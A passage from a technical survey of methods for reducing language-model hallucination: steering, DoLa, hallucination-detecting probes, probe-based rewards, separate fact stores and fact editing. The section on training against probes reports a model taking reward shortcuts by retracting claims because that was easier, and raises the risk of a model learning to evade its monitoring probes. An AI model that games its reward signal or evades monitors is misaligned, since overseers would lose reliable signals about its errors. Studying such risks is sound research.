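$$x_h + \alpha\,\sigma_h\,\theta_h$$

where $\sigma_h$ is the standard deviation of the head's output along that direction and $\alpha$ is 15. The added vector never changes, so an engineer can store it in the model's bias terms at almost no running cost. But a shift of 15 standard deviations takes a head far outside its normal range. As with the known-name features, success at that strength doesn't show that the model normally uses the direction.

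TruthfulQA counts "I have no comment" as a true answer, so the main score multiplies the share of true answers by the share of informative ones. All the methods in the table used the same 5% of the questions as training data or examples.

| LLaMA 7B on TruthfulQA | True (%) | True × informative (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 31.6 | 30.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 47.1 | 36.1 |
| Intervention | 49.1 | 43.5 |
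| Example answers in the prompt | 49.5 | 49.5 |
| Examples and intervention | 53.5 | 51.4 |

Putting examples in the prompt worked better than the intervention, and adding the intervention to those examples gained only two more points. The choice of direction and heads still mattered. In a separate comparison, the intervention scored 42.3%, compared with 31.2% for a random direction and 35.4% for an intervention on every head.

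The gains were larger in two versions of the model trained to follow instructions. The main score rose from 32.5% to 65.1% in Alpaca and from 51.5% to 74.0% in Vicuna. Judging from its scores, Vicuna's share of informative answers fell from about 93% to 84%, and Li and colleagues found that stronger shifts produced more replies of "I have no comment". The same vectors raised LLaMA's scores on three other question sets by 1.5 to 4.7 points. Those tests only measured which candidate answer the model ranked highest, so they don't show that it wrote fewer false statements.

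### DoLa

Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, compared the predictions of different layers instead. Their method assumes that later layers add factual knowledge, while earlier ones often favor words that merely sound plausible. It applies the logit lens to an earlier layer $M$ and scores each possible next token $x$ by

$$\log \frac{q_N(x)}{q_M(x)}$$

where $q_N$ and $q_M$ are the probabilities from the final layer and layer $M$. At each step, the method picks the layer $M$ whose predictions differ most from the final ones. It also rules out any token with less than a tenth of the top token's final probability.

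Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Washington State, which is Olympia. An early layer gives "Seattle" a probability of 50% and "Olympia" 5%, and the final layer gives "Seattle" 50% and "Olympia" 30%. Ordinary decoding would choose "Seattle". DoLa chooses "Olympia", because the ratio of final to early probability is 6 for "Olympia" and 1 for "Seattle". It would also boost a false answer whose probability rose in the later layers, because the formula includes no separate information about what is true.

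DoLa raised the combined TruthfulQA score by 12 to 17 points in four LLaMA models. The largest gain, in the 33B model, came from a drop in refusals from 38.1% to 8.2% of answers, but the model's share of true answers also fell, from 62.5% to 56.4%. On a multiple-choice test of whether the model ranked a true answer first, DoLa raised the score by 6.6 points in the 7B model and by less than one point in the 13B and 65B models, and lowered it by 1.2 points in the 33B model.

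*Steering off Course* (2025) reports that the original multiple-choice scores mistakenly used the raw differences between layers instead of the final normalized probabilities. Correcting this made DoLa's gain in the first LLaMA models much smaller, though still substantial. Except in Pythia, most improvements in the other models tested were not statistically significant, and Qwen 2 7B and Llama 2 70B did slightly worse on some measures.

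The evidence for longer text is also limited. Chuang and colleagues tested whether models preferred accurate continuations of news and Wikipedia passages, and DoLa raised their scores by 0.2 to 3.7 points. DoLa tended to make models repeat sentences when they wrote long chains of reasoning, so the researchers added a penalty for repetition. DoLa needs no labeled examples, but it needs a custom decoding loop because it computes predictions from several layers for each token (*Knowing but Not Correcting*, 2026).

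### Flagging false details as the model writes them

A probe can mark the parts of a text that are probably false without changing the text. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to do this for names, dates, citations and similar details in long answers. Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet extracted these details from the training answers and used web search to check each one.

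The simplest version is a linear probe that reads the residual stream at a layer near the end of the network:

$$p_i = \sigma(w \cdot h_i + b)$$

Here $h_i$ is the vector at token $i$, $\sigma$ maps the result to between 0 and 1, and $p_i$ is the estimated probability that the token belongs to a false detail. If "born in 2002" has the wrong year, only the last digits are wrong. The training loss therefore puts increasing weight on the highest score within each phrase, so the other tokens don't need high scores. A stronger version also trains LoRA matrices in the layers below the probe.

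The table compares the probes with two measures of uncertainty. Token entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Semantic entropy measures how much several sampled answers differ in meaning.

| AUROC, Llama 3.3 70B | Long factual answers | Long medical answers | Trivia | Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
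| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| LoRA probe | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

The training data excluded the medical and math question sets. The math result is the better evidence that the signal carries over to new subjects, because the training questions already included some on medicine. The probes' advantage is clearest in long answers. In Llama 3.1 8B, token entropy beat the linear probe on trivia (0.94 against 0.92), and semantic entropy slightly beat it on math. Probes trained on long answers worked almost as well on trivia as probes trained on trivia, but trivia-trained probes scored about 0.10 lower on long answers. This suggests that the many detectors tested only on short questions may work less well on long answers.

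LoRA probes also worked on text from other models, usually scoring only 0.02 to 0.04 lower. In that setup, the probe's model reads the text without access to the activations of the model that wrote it, so most of the signal doesn't depend on internal information about how the original model produced a claim. The main advantage of probing the original model is probably that it takes less compute, since no second model has to read the answer.

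Obeso and colleagues don't consider the probes reliable enough for deployment. On long answers, the best probes catch about 70% of false details if they are allowed to flag 10% of true ones. In an answer with 50 true and 15 false details, they would catch 10 or 11 of the false ones and wrongly flag five true ones. The labels also contain errors. When the researchers planted false details in Wikipedia passages, the labeling procedure found 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged details. The probes mainly detect invented details and can miss a false relationship between two real people or places.

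The researchers also used the probe to stop Llama 3.3 70B and replace its answer with "I don't know" whenever a token's score passed a threshold. Without the probe, the model attempted about 80% of questions in a hard trivia set and got fewer than 30% of those right. Lower thresholds made the remaining answers more accurate, but a threshold low enough to meaningfully reduce false answers also removed about half of the correct ones.

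### Using probes as rewards

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes to train Gemma 3 12B to correct itself. They gave it questions from the dataset that Obeso and colleagues had built, with an added request for as many specific details as possible. The process has four steps:

1. A localization probe marks each factual claim in the model's answer.
2. A classification probe estimates the probability that the claim is false and flags it at 0.7 or more.
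3. In a separate context, the model decides whether to maintain, correct or retract the flagged claim, and writes a short remark.
4. Another probe estimates whether the remark resolves the error, and reinforcement learning uses this estimate as the reward.

In one answer, the trained model wrote that the European Commission had blocked Siemens from buying Alstom's rail signaling business in 2005. The Commission actually blocked the two companies' merger in 2019. In its remark, the model wrote that it wasn't aware of such a decision in 2005 and advised the user to check. This counted as a successful retraction.

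A correction can earn a larger reward than a retraction because it has to supply the right fact, which is harder. If the probe gives a correction a probability of 0.8, the reward is 0.8. A retraction with the same probability earns at most 0.65 × 0.8 = 0.52, and less if the model retracts too often. Unreadable remarks earn a negative reward and vague ones earn nothing.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, provided the labels for all the probes. It extracted about five million claims from Gemma's answers, checked them with web search, and judged whether Gemma's remarks resolved the errors. Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini directly as the reward for 300 training steps would have cost at least $344,000 in search fees. The probes cost about $3,800, roughly 90 times less per rewarded remark. But this leaves out the cost of training the reward probes. Gemini graded about 660,000 remarks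 for them, which would cost around $23,000 at the same price. Including that cost, a single training run with probes would be about 13 times cheaper than one with Gemini, though later runs could reuse the probes.

### Where the 58% reduction comes from

The paper reports 58% fewer hallucinations for the whole system, which includes the probes and chooses each remark from 32 candidates. The next table shows the average number of false claims per answer over three runs.

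| | False claims per answer | Reduction (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | – |
| Trained model on its own | 15.8 | 10 |
| With remarks placed in the text | 9.6 | 35 |
| After counting the errors that the remarks resolve | 7.4 | 13 |

Training alone removed only a tenth of the false claims. Most of the reduction came from inserting remarks into the text as the model wrote, which led it to make fewer false claims afterward. The final 13 points come from the remarks' direct effect, minus the harm they do to true claims. The false statement stays in the answer, followed by a remark such as "actually, let me check that".

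The remarks can reduce false claims even without training. When the researchers used the same probes to place the original model's remarks in its text, false claims fell from 17.5 to 13.0 per answer. Yet only about a fifth of its remarks on real errors resolved them. Even wrong remarks seem to make the later text more cautious. The main comparison has no version with similar remarks at random points, so it doesn't show how much of this effect depends on the probes finding the right claims.

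Including the direct effect, the reduction was about 31% for the original model with probes and remarks in the text. It was also 31% for the trained model when its remarks stayed outside the text. Training and in-text remarks were about equally useful separately, and the large reduction required both.

Ordinary fine-tuning on the same corrections and retractions, followed by the same monitoring and in-text remarks, gave a 39% reduction. This suggests that reinforcement learning itself helps, although the fine-tuning result comes from a single run. The probes also captured information that the model didn't express in words. Using them to choose the best of 256 remarks by the original model resolved about 34% of the flagged errors, compared with 22% using the model's own written ratings.

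The trained model's scores on ten standard benchmarks stayed close to the original's, with the largest drop on MMLU (69.2% to 67.2%). But in about 3% of answers, a wrong remark disrupted the rest of the text. In one, the model retracted its claim that a US Supreme Court case existed, although the case was real, and then kept interrupting itself to say that it had never heard of the case.

Gemini graded the evaluation using nearly the same instructions that had produced its training labels. If Gemini consistently misjudges some kind of claim, the probes can learn the mistake and the evaluation will count it as a success. Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 examples by hand, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it. They all work at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability technology, so they have a commercial interest in the result. A replication by another group would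 be most informative if it used a different grader and ordinary questions that ask for fewer details.

### Does the model learn to satisfy the probe?

Training a model against a probe can teach it to fool the probe. Prasad and colleagues block one way of doing this by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model as it reads the trained model's remarks. The trained model therefore can't raise its reward by changing its own activations, but it could still learn to word wrong remarks in ways that the probes score highly.

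Gemini's grades suggest this wasn't the main effect. With one remark per flagged error, the share of real errors the model resolved rose from 17% to 52% during training. The model also didn't become much better at hiding false claims from the monitoring probes, which caught 62% before training and 61% after.

However, the model showed signs of taking shortcuts. After 60 training steps, it successfully retracted about half of the flagged errors but corrected fewer than 3%, down from 4% at the start. It had learned to retract first because that was easier. The adjustment that makes frequent retractions less rewarding then shifted it back toward corrections.

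Training also reduced the share of wrongly flagged true claims that the model left alone, from roughly 30–45% to almost zero, because the model is never rewarded for maintaining a claim. In the full system, the probes wrongly flag about 0.9 true claims per answer, and the model casts doubt on nearly every one. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that longer training might also teach the model to evade the probes.

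### Retrieval, abstention and penalties for guessing

A model can correct an error only if it has learned the right answer. In the full system, the probes caught 56% of false claims. Of those, the model corrected 22% (about 12% of all false claims) and retracted another 36%.

Retrieval can supply facts that the model lacks, but Obeso and colleagues point out that a single sentence can contain tens of claims that each need several searches to check. Probes could reduce the number of searches by choosing which claims to check. In the original Gemma model, they flagged roughly 12 of the 64 claims in an average answer and caught 62% of the false ones. Checking only the flagged claims would take about a fifth as many searches but would miss the other 38% of false claims. Prasad and colleagues suggest a related design that passes claims to a checker that uses more compute when the probe's result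 is uncertain.

Developers can also train a model to abstain from answering, as Meta did with Llama 3. This needs no probe after training, and when the model abstains, it makes no false statement that it must later retract. The fine-tuning baseline in *Features as Rewards* taught the model to respond to flagged claims, so it doesn't show whether the probe-based method works better than training a model to abstain in the first place.

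Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that the usual scoring of models encourages guessing, and proposed penalizing wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses $c$ points and "I don't know" earns zero. If the model's answer has a probability $p$ of being right, answering pays off on average only when

$$p - c(1-p) > 0, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

Suppose a correct answer earns one point and abstaining earns zero. With no penalty for wrong answers, any guess is worth making. With a penalty of one point, answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being correct is above 50%, and with a penalty of three points, only if it is above 75%.

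The penalty also changes how a probe-based system compares with an ordinary one. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions, with 24 right and 56 wrong, and adding a monitor reduces this to 12 right and 15 wrong. Accuracy falls from 24% to 12%, so the monitored system looks worse by that measure, but with a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, the total score rises from −32 to −3. This kind of scoring gives developers a reason to train models to abstain or to use whatever signals they have, although it doesn't identify which answers are doubtful.

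### Arguments that hallucination is unavoidable

There is also theoretical work on how far any of these methods could go. Kalai and Vempala proved in 2024 that a calibrated model, whose probabilities match how often things occur, must hallucinate at a rate at least as high as the share of facts that appeared exactly once in its training data. This is a statistical limit on what a model can learn about rare facts. Retrieval changes the problem by supplying the fact when the question is asked, so the model doesn't have to rely on having learned it in training.

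Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, makes a different argument, about how a model combines information from its parts. An ideal answer would report the model's knowledge truthfully, add no confidence beyond what the parts supply, use every relevant part, and be the best answer that the knowledge allows. Karpowicz argues that under certain conditions no answer can do all four.

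One of its examples is a question about the outcome of trade talks, where the model has learned that the talks took place but not how they ended. Inventing an agreement would be untruthful, and refusing to answer would waste what the model has learned. Describing the talks and stating that the outcome is unknown would be honest, but users might prefer a more decisive answer.

The first version of the argument treats parts of the model, such as attention heads, as bidders in an auction, competing to influence the answer. Here the conflict arises only when the parts compete over a fact they all hold. In the second version, which is based on probabilities, the parts must assign different values to the token that actually occurs. The third version models a transformer that adds its parts' logits, and there the extra confidence always appears under the paper's chosen way of accounting for it.

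Suppose two parts of a model each give "Paris" odds of 4 to 1 over "Rome", or a probability of 80%. Adding their logits multiplies their odds, giving 16 to 1, or about 94%, so the combined answer is more confident than either part's. If the parts use independent evidence and both answers were equally likely at first, 94% is the correct probability. The increase would be unjustified if both parts used the same evidence. The increase alone therefore doesn't show that the model is overconfident or that its answer is wrong.

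Karpowicz accepts that the theorems don't prove that an answer must be false, or that every model or query must fail. The theorems define hallucination as excess confidence, which can accompany a correct answer. They also allow for a system that makes far fewer false statements by giving less complete answers. The paper does claim that no internal signal can guarantee truth in the worst case, but a probe can be useful without a guarantee. Karpowicz proposes checking whether an answer stays within a set of approved evidence. That check doesn't depend on the model's internal signals, although an answer that passes can still be false if the evidence is wrong.

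## Can facts be stored apart from the rest of the model?

Editing, compression and probing all start from a trained model that stores facts in the same weights as everything else. Developers can instead design a model so that training puts much of its factual knowledge in a separate store. The main network could then be smaller, engineers could correct a fact by changing its entry, and the model could look up an answer instead of guessing.

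### How many parameters a fact takes up

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on invented biographies, so they knew exactly how much information the text contained. Each biography gives a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and working city. Nearly all the values are random, so a model has to memorize them.

An attribute with $D$ equally likely values carries $\log_2 D$ bits. There are 67,200 possible birth dates (16.0 bits), 200 birth cities (7.6), 300 universities (8.2), 100 majors (6.6) and 263 employers (8.0). The working city adds nothing because it follows from the employer, and a choice of two pronouns adds 1 bit. The total is about 48 bits per person, excluding the name.

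Models of many sizes and shapes stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training. At that rate, the facts about one person take up 24 parameters. With only 100 exposures, capacity fell to 1 bit per parameter, so the same facts needed twice as many parameters.

Quantizing the models to 8 bits didn't reduce their capacity, but quantizing to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter. At 4 bits, storing the facts about one person takes 68 parameters, or 34 bytes, compared with 24 bytes at 8 bits. So for a model already full of facts, 4-bit storage is less efficient than 8-bit storage.

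Real training text is less favorable for storing facts than these biographies. When seven-eighths of the text was junk and the model saw each useful fact 100 times, its capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20. Marking the useful text with a special token reduced the loss to a factor of 2. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a different capacity estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter, and another estimate that memorizing all of Wikidata, a public database of facts, would take about a trillion parameters.

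Models without any MLP blocks came close to the same 2 bits, so attention weights can evidently store facts. The size and shape of MLP blocks therefore don't prove that facts must be stored in them.

### Models that learn to look facts up

Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, moved facts into a database that people can read. Later work calls their design a limited-memory language model. It works as follows:

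1. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, marks the facts in 1,000 documents. A smaller model learns from these examples and marks the rest of a Wikipedia corpus of 3 billion tokens. Each fact becomes a database entry such as (Eiffel Tower, city) → Paris.
2. The language model trains on the same text with the lookups inserted. The loss leaves out the set $V$ of tokens that the database returns:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t \notin V} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

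3. When the trained model reaches a fact, it writes a query with the entity and the relation. A search program inserts the value of the closest entry, and the model continues from there.

The model thus learns to look up the tower's city but is not trained to recall "Paris". The database holds 54.6 million entries. If each contained 10 bits of information, memorizing them at 2 bits per parameter would take about 270 million parameters, most of the capacity of the largest model in the study.

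That model has 382 million parameters. It was more factually accurate than a model of the same design trained on the same text without lookups. A trusted source supported 31.9% of the statements in its short biographies, compared with 14.0% for the model without lookups, and its accuracy at completing factual sentences was 58.1%, compared with 52.0%. The two models scored about the same on five tests of language understanding. The biography score is close to that of Llama 2 7B (34.0%), but about two-thirds of the statements were still unsupported.

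Deleting a fact only requires deleting its entry. Zhao and colleagues tested this with invented authors, removing the entries for 5% of the data. A statistical test couldn't distinguish the resulting model from one that had never learned those facts, and its other abilities didn't suffer. This was an easy case, however, because all the training text about these authors was fully marked. Facts about a real person may also appear in passages that the marking model missed, and the weights could then retain them.

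*Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) replaced the written queries with vectors. When the model outputs a marker that opens a lookup, its final-layer activation at that token becomes the query, and the database returns a short span of source text. A second loss trains each query vector to match the vector of a written question with the same answer. The table shows results for 360-million-parameter models trained on the same 90 billion tokens of web text, with a database of 240 million entries from Wikipedia.

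| Score (%) | Ordinary model | With lookups | Same model, lookups blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 18.6 | 36.9 | 9.2 |
| PopQA | 18.9 | 50.6 | 17.3 |
| SimpleQA | 1.3 | 21.7 | 0.5 |
| Completing factual sentences | 50.5 | 54.5 | 33.3 |
| Supported statements in biographies | 11.9 | 33.3 | 16.2 |

With lookups blocked, the model did worse than the ordinary model on four of the five tests, as expected if training kept many facts out of the weights. Part of the drop may instead come from blocking the markers, which forces the model to continue in a way it was not trained to. The model still completed a third of the factual sentences, so the separation is incomplete.

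Both designs came from wanting to avoid the difficulty of changing facts spread through the weights, rather than from locating facts inside a network. The researchers used the loss to control what the weights learn. *KARLA* (2026) adapts the idea for users who already have a database and want a model to answer from it.

### Engram's table of short phrases

Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, describe Engram, a design from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its store holds learned vectors, which people can't read, and the model consults it at every token:

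1. Engram takes the last two tokens and the last three, ignoring differences such as capitalization.
2. Hash functions turn each sequence into row numbers. The same sequence always leads to the same rows, but different sequences can share a row. Engram therefore uses eight functions for each length, so that two phrases rarely share all their rows.
3. It joins the retrieved rows into one vector $e$ and compares this with the residual stream $h$ to decide how much to add:

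$$\alpha = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{norm}(h)\cdot \mathrm{norm}(W_K e)}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \text{addition} = \alpha\, W_V e$$

If the retrieved vector doesn't fit the context, the gate $\alpha$ is close to zero. In the examples the researchers plotted, the gate opened at the end of names and set phrases such as "Alexander the Great" and "By the way". A small filtering step follows the gate.

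The training objective is ordinary next-token prediction, which doesn't require the model to put facts in the table and reasoning elsewhere. The comparison model is a mixture-of-experts model with the same total size (26.7 billion parameters), the same number of parameters active per token (3.8 billion) and the same training text. The model with the table has 55 routed experts instead of 72, which makes room for the table's 5.7 billion parameters. A third model has a larger table, and its total size doesn't match that of the other two.

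| Score (%) | No table, 26.7B | Engram, 26.7B | Engram, 39.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| PopQA | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |
| MMLU | 57.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| GSM8K | 58.4 | 60.6 | 62.6 |
| MATH | 28.3 | 30.7 | 30.6 |

At equal size, Engram's table added 5 points on reasoning tasks but only 0.2 on PopQA, which asks about many obscure subjects. Engram seems to make better use of parameters in general without greatly improving factual memory. In smaller models, the loss was lowest when the table took 20% to 25% of the parameters that are inactive at any given token, so the table can't replace the experts.

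Newer models also use this approach. According to *Let the Gate Decide* (2026), DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has Engram layers at blocks 2 and 15, the same blocks as in the 26.7-billion-parameter model. *NGM* (2026) describes a similar gated table in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next.

### Does Engram take over recall?

Interpretability research directly influenced Engram. Cheng and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of how a model reads "Diana, Princess of Wales". At the word "Wales", the activations first represented the country, then the title, and only at layer 6 Diana herself. A lookup table could supply that final representation in one step and leave those layers free for other work.

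Two internal measurements suggest that the table shortens the early processing of names, but neither shows where the model gets its facts. In the logit lens measurement, predictions from the early layers were closer to the final predictions in the Engram model than in the comparison model. In the second measurement, which compared activations at the end of names, layer 5 of the Engram model most resembled about layer 12 of the comparison model.

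The third test comes closer to showing that the table stores facts. When the researchers switched off the table's output, the model kept only 29% of its TriviaQA score but 81% to 93% of its reading comprehension scores. They conclude that the table is the main store of factual knowledge. But the model never trained without the table, and the result would be much the same if the table only identified names. Without a clear signal for "Eiffel Tower", later MLP blocks couldn't retrieve the tower's city even if they stored it. The test therefore shows only that recall in this model depends on the table.

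Causal tracing could help to settle whether the table has taken over recall. If it has, restoring the outputs of the middle MLP blocks at the end of a name should do less to recover the correct answer in the Engram model than in the comparison model. The paper doesn't report such a test, and all its evidence comes from the developers.

### Editing the table

A lookup table removes one difficulty of locate-then-edit methods, because the text itself determines which entries are active. *EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used this to edit facts in LongCat-Flash-Lite, which has a table of phrase vectors similar to Engram's, but didn't test Engram itself.

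As in ROME, gradient descent first finds the change $\delta$ at the end of the subject's name that produces the new answer, here across several phrasings that the model generates. The method then divides this change among the active entries:

$$\min_U\ \|AU - B\|^2 + \sum_j \lambda_j\|u_j\|^2$$

Each row of $A$ marks which entries one phrasing activates, the matching row of $B$ is the desired change, and $u_j$ is the update to entry $j$. The penalty $\lambda_j$ is larger for short or common phrases because they appear in many unrelated texts. If a prompt activates a two-token entry with a penalty of 0.3 and a three-token entry with a penalty of 0.1, the solution puts 23% of the desired change in the first and 70% in the second, and the remaining 7% is not made.

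The table shows results after 2,000 sequential CounterFact edits. MoEEdit changes the experts' weights, while the simpler table method fine-tunes only the entries active at the end of the subject's name.

| | Efficacy (%) | Generalization (%) | Specificity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 9.5 | 11.2 | 86.8 |
| MoEEdit | 99.1 | 67.1 | 63.5 |
| Fine-tuning the subject's table entries | 99.0 | 59.1 | 85.2 |
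| EngramEdit | 99.5 | 97.0 | 85.2 |

Both table methods barely disturbed neighboring facts, seemingly because they confine the edit to the subject's entries. EngramEdit's advantage is on rephrased prompts, and comes mostly from updating the entries that other phrasings activate. After 5,000 edits, the model kept over 96% of its average score on six general tasks, though it lost more on judging whether two sentences mean the same thing.

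EngramEdit was nearly three times as accurate as the best competing method on chained questions when the model wrote out its reasoning. When the model had to answer immediately, EngramEdit did about as well as ordinary fine-tuning. Writing out an intermediate name activates that name's edited entries, which probably explains the difference. The experiments didn't include retrieval from a database or the stricter QAEdit test.

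Cai and colleagues also switched off the updates for one fact at a time. This undid the edit, while switching off the same number of unrelated updates had no effect. So the new answer comes from the table, but the old one may have been stored elsewhere and overridden by the edit.

The entries are also tied to phrases rather than facts, so "Eiffel Tower" and "the Iron Lady" activate different entries even though they refer to the same landmark. About 2% of the rephrased prompts activated none of the entries changed to edit their fact, and these prompts accounted for half of the failures on rephrased prompts.

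### Memories grouped by topic

In *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues at Apple (2025) developed a third design, intended for phones and other small devices. They sorted 3.2 billion documents into 16 topics, divided each topic into 16 smaller ones, and repeated this until they had four levels. Each topic in the upper three levels has its own block of extra MLP neurons. For each question, the system picks the closest topic at each level and adds those neurons to the main model.

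A 160-million-parameter model fetches 18 million parameters in this way from a bank of 4.6 billion. Training again uses next-token prediction, but each document updates only the main model and the blocks for its own topics, so unrelated text is less likely to overwrite a rare fact.

Pouransari and colleagues added facts in MLP neurons because earlier research had described MLP blocks as key-value memories. They also tested LoRA matrices and learned attention keys and values, but the added neurons worked best at every size. This is good evidence that MLP neurons are an efficient place to add facts, whether or not ordinary models store most of their facts there.

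As a control, the researchers trained one generic block of the same size and used it for every question. On tests that need specific knowledge, the 160-million-parameter model scored 35.7% with the generic block and 40.3% with fetched ones. With fetched blocks, it nearly matched an ordinary 410-million-parameter model trained on the same number of tokens, which scored 41.1%. The small model was further behind on tests of common knowledge and reading, scoring 48.7% against 53.2%.

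Blocking the best-matching sixteenth of the bank reduced a 410-million-parameter model's accuracy on the atomic numbers of elements from 70% to 20%, so the model's recall of those facts depends on the fetched blocks. However, each block covers a whole topic, so removing one would also remove much else, and the researchers didn't test editing single facts.

### What separation costs

These designs reduce the fast memory that a model needs, but not its total storage. Apple's 160-million-parameter model takes up about 0.3 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, and its bank takes up 9 gigabytes. Cheng and colleagues kept a table of 100 billion parameters in a computer's ordinary memory, which slowed the model by at most 2.8%. At 16 bits per parameter, the table would take up 200 gigabytes. The largest database in *Co-LMLM* has 2.2 billion entries. Even at 100 bytes each, they would take up 220 gigabytes,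 while the model takes up less than one gigabyte.

Lookups can also fail. In *Co-LMLM*, forcing the model to query the database before answering raised scores by up to 9.3 points, so the model often doesn't query it when it should. Most of its errors on PopQA came from retrieving the wrong entry, and it rarely misused a correct one. Retrieving a wrong entry still produces a false statement, although an engineer can trace the error to its source and correct it.

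The boundary between facts and everything else is harder to draw. Zhao and colleagues keep common knowledge, such as the fact that people have birthplaces, in the weights and move specific values, such as Napoleon's birthplace, to the database. Many facts fall between the two. A model needs to know that France is a country to recognize that a question about its head of state has an answer, and looking up every such fact would slow it down. Their database also holds only facts that can be written as an entity, a relation and a value, which leaves out explanations, procedures and most of what a model uses to reason.

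## Do these methods beat simpler ones, and are they used?

Developers can already change what a language model writes by rewording the prompt or fine-tuning, and they can detect many properties of a text with an ordinary classifier. They have little reason to adopt an interpretability method unless it works better than these tools or takes fewer resources. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 compare general interpretability techniques, such as steering and sparse autoencoders, with these simpler tools.

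### Steering against prompting and fine-tuning

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve ways to make a model include a chosen concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in its answers. The 500 concepts came from automatically generated labels for sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each concept, the training data consisted of 72 responses that include it, written by a larger model, and 72 ordinary responses from Gemma.

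The steered model then answered ten everyday instructions for each concept. A language model rated every answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept ($c$), followed the instruction ($i$) and read fluently ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, but a single 0 makes the score 0, so a model that only repeats "Golden Gate Bridge" scores 0. The researchers tried 14 steering strengths for each concept, using half of the instructions to choose the best strength and the other half to score it. They also tested how well most of the methods detect a concept in a text.

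| Average over both models | Steering (0–2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | – |
| LoRA | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen with the training data | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
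| Word counts | – | 0.914 |

Prompting performed best, and its lead was larger in the 9B model, which follows instructions better. ReFT-r1, a new method that trains one direction to both detect and steer, came close to prompting only in the 2B model. The linear probe was among the best detectors but one of the worst at steering, so a direction that reveals a concept may give little control over it. Using the training data to choose autoencoder features also greatly improved detection but not steering.

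Using activations improved detection only slightly over using the text alone. A classifier that only counts words scored 0.914, although it may have relied on the writing habits of the model that produced the examples.

*AxBench* classes LoReFT, the runner-up in steering, as a form of fine-tuning. LoReFT trains small changes to a model's activations and leaves its weights unchanged. According to *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, interpretability findings inspired this kind of training. Research on a model's internals can therefore lead to a competitive method even when steering directly with features works badly.

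### Better labels for the features

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the poor results for autoencoders are partly due to the features' labels, which often describe single words and miss broader ideas. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced these labels with tags, such as "baseball", that people had put on posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums. For every post, they measured the share of tokens that activated each feature, then matched features to the tags that this share predicted best. They kept at most 50 matches per forum and steered Gemma 2 9B with each matched feature.

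In several forums, the features steered about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*, where LoRA scored about 0.6 on this model. Prompting still did better. The comparison with LoRA is uneven because LoRA's score comes from the original concepts, not the new tags. Prompting scored higher on the new tags than on the old labels, so the tags may be easier, and LoRA might have scored higher on them too.

Jørgensen and Hansen also started with the features and kept only the best matches. A developer usually starts with a concept, and the autoencoder may have no good feature for it. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model and consider it more useful for checking what a feature means than for use in a product.

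### Predicting side effects

Some of this damage shows up on ordinary tasks. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that strengthening refusal features made a model better at resisting attempts to bypass its safety training, but lowered its scores on several benchmarks, even with harmless inputs. Engineers normally find such effects by testing the model after they steer it.

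Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tried to identify the cleaner features in advance. Suppose $d_f$ is the direction that steering adds to the residual stream $h$, $\alpha$ is its strength, and $\phi_j(h)$ is the activity of some feature $j$ in a later layer. For a small push, that activity changes by roughly

$$\Delta u_j \approx \alpha\,\nabla_h\phi_j(h)\cdot d_f$$

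A direction that overlaps with what many later features respond to should therefore disturb many of them. Duan measured properties that require no steering, such as a feature's similarity to other features, how often it is active at the same time as them, and its direct effect on the logits. Duan then trained a regression on some of the 300 features sampled in each model and used it to rank the rest from clean to messy.

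The table compares the two ends of this ranking on new texts. Consistency is 1 if steering moves the logits along the same line for every text. Spread is the number of later features that change noticeably, relative to the size of the effect on the logits. Bold marks statistically significant differences.

| | Consistency: clean | Consistency: messy | Spread: clean | Spread: messy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
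| GPT-2 small | **0.610** | **0.538** | **3.49** | **4.01** |
| Pythia 70M | **0.879** | **0.803** | 0.68 | 0.71 |
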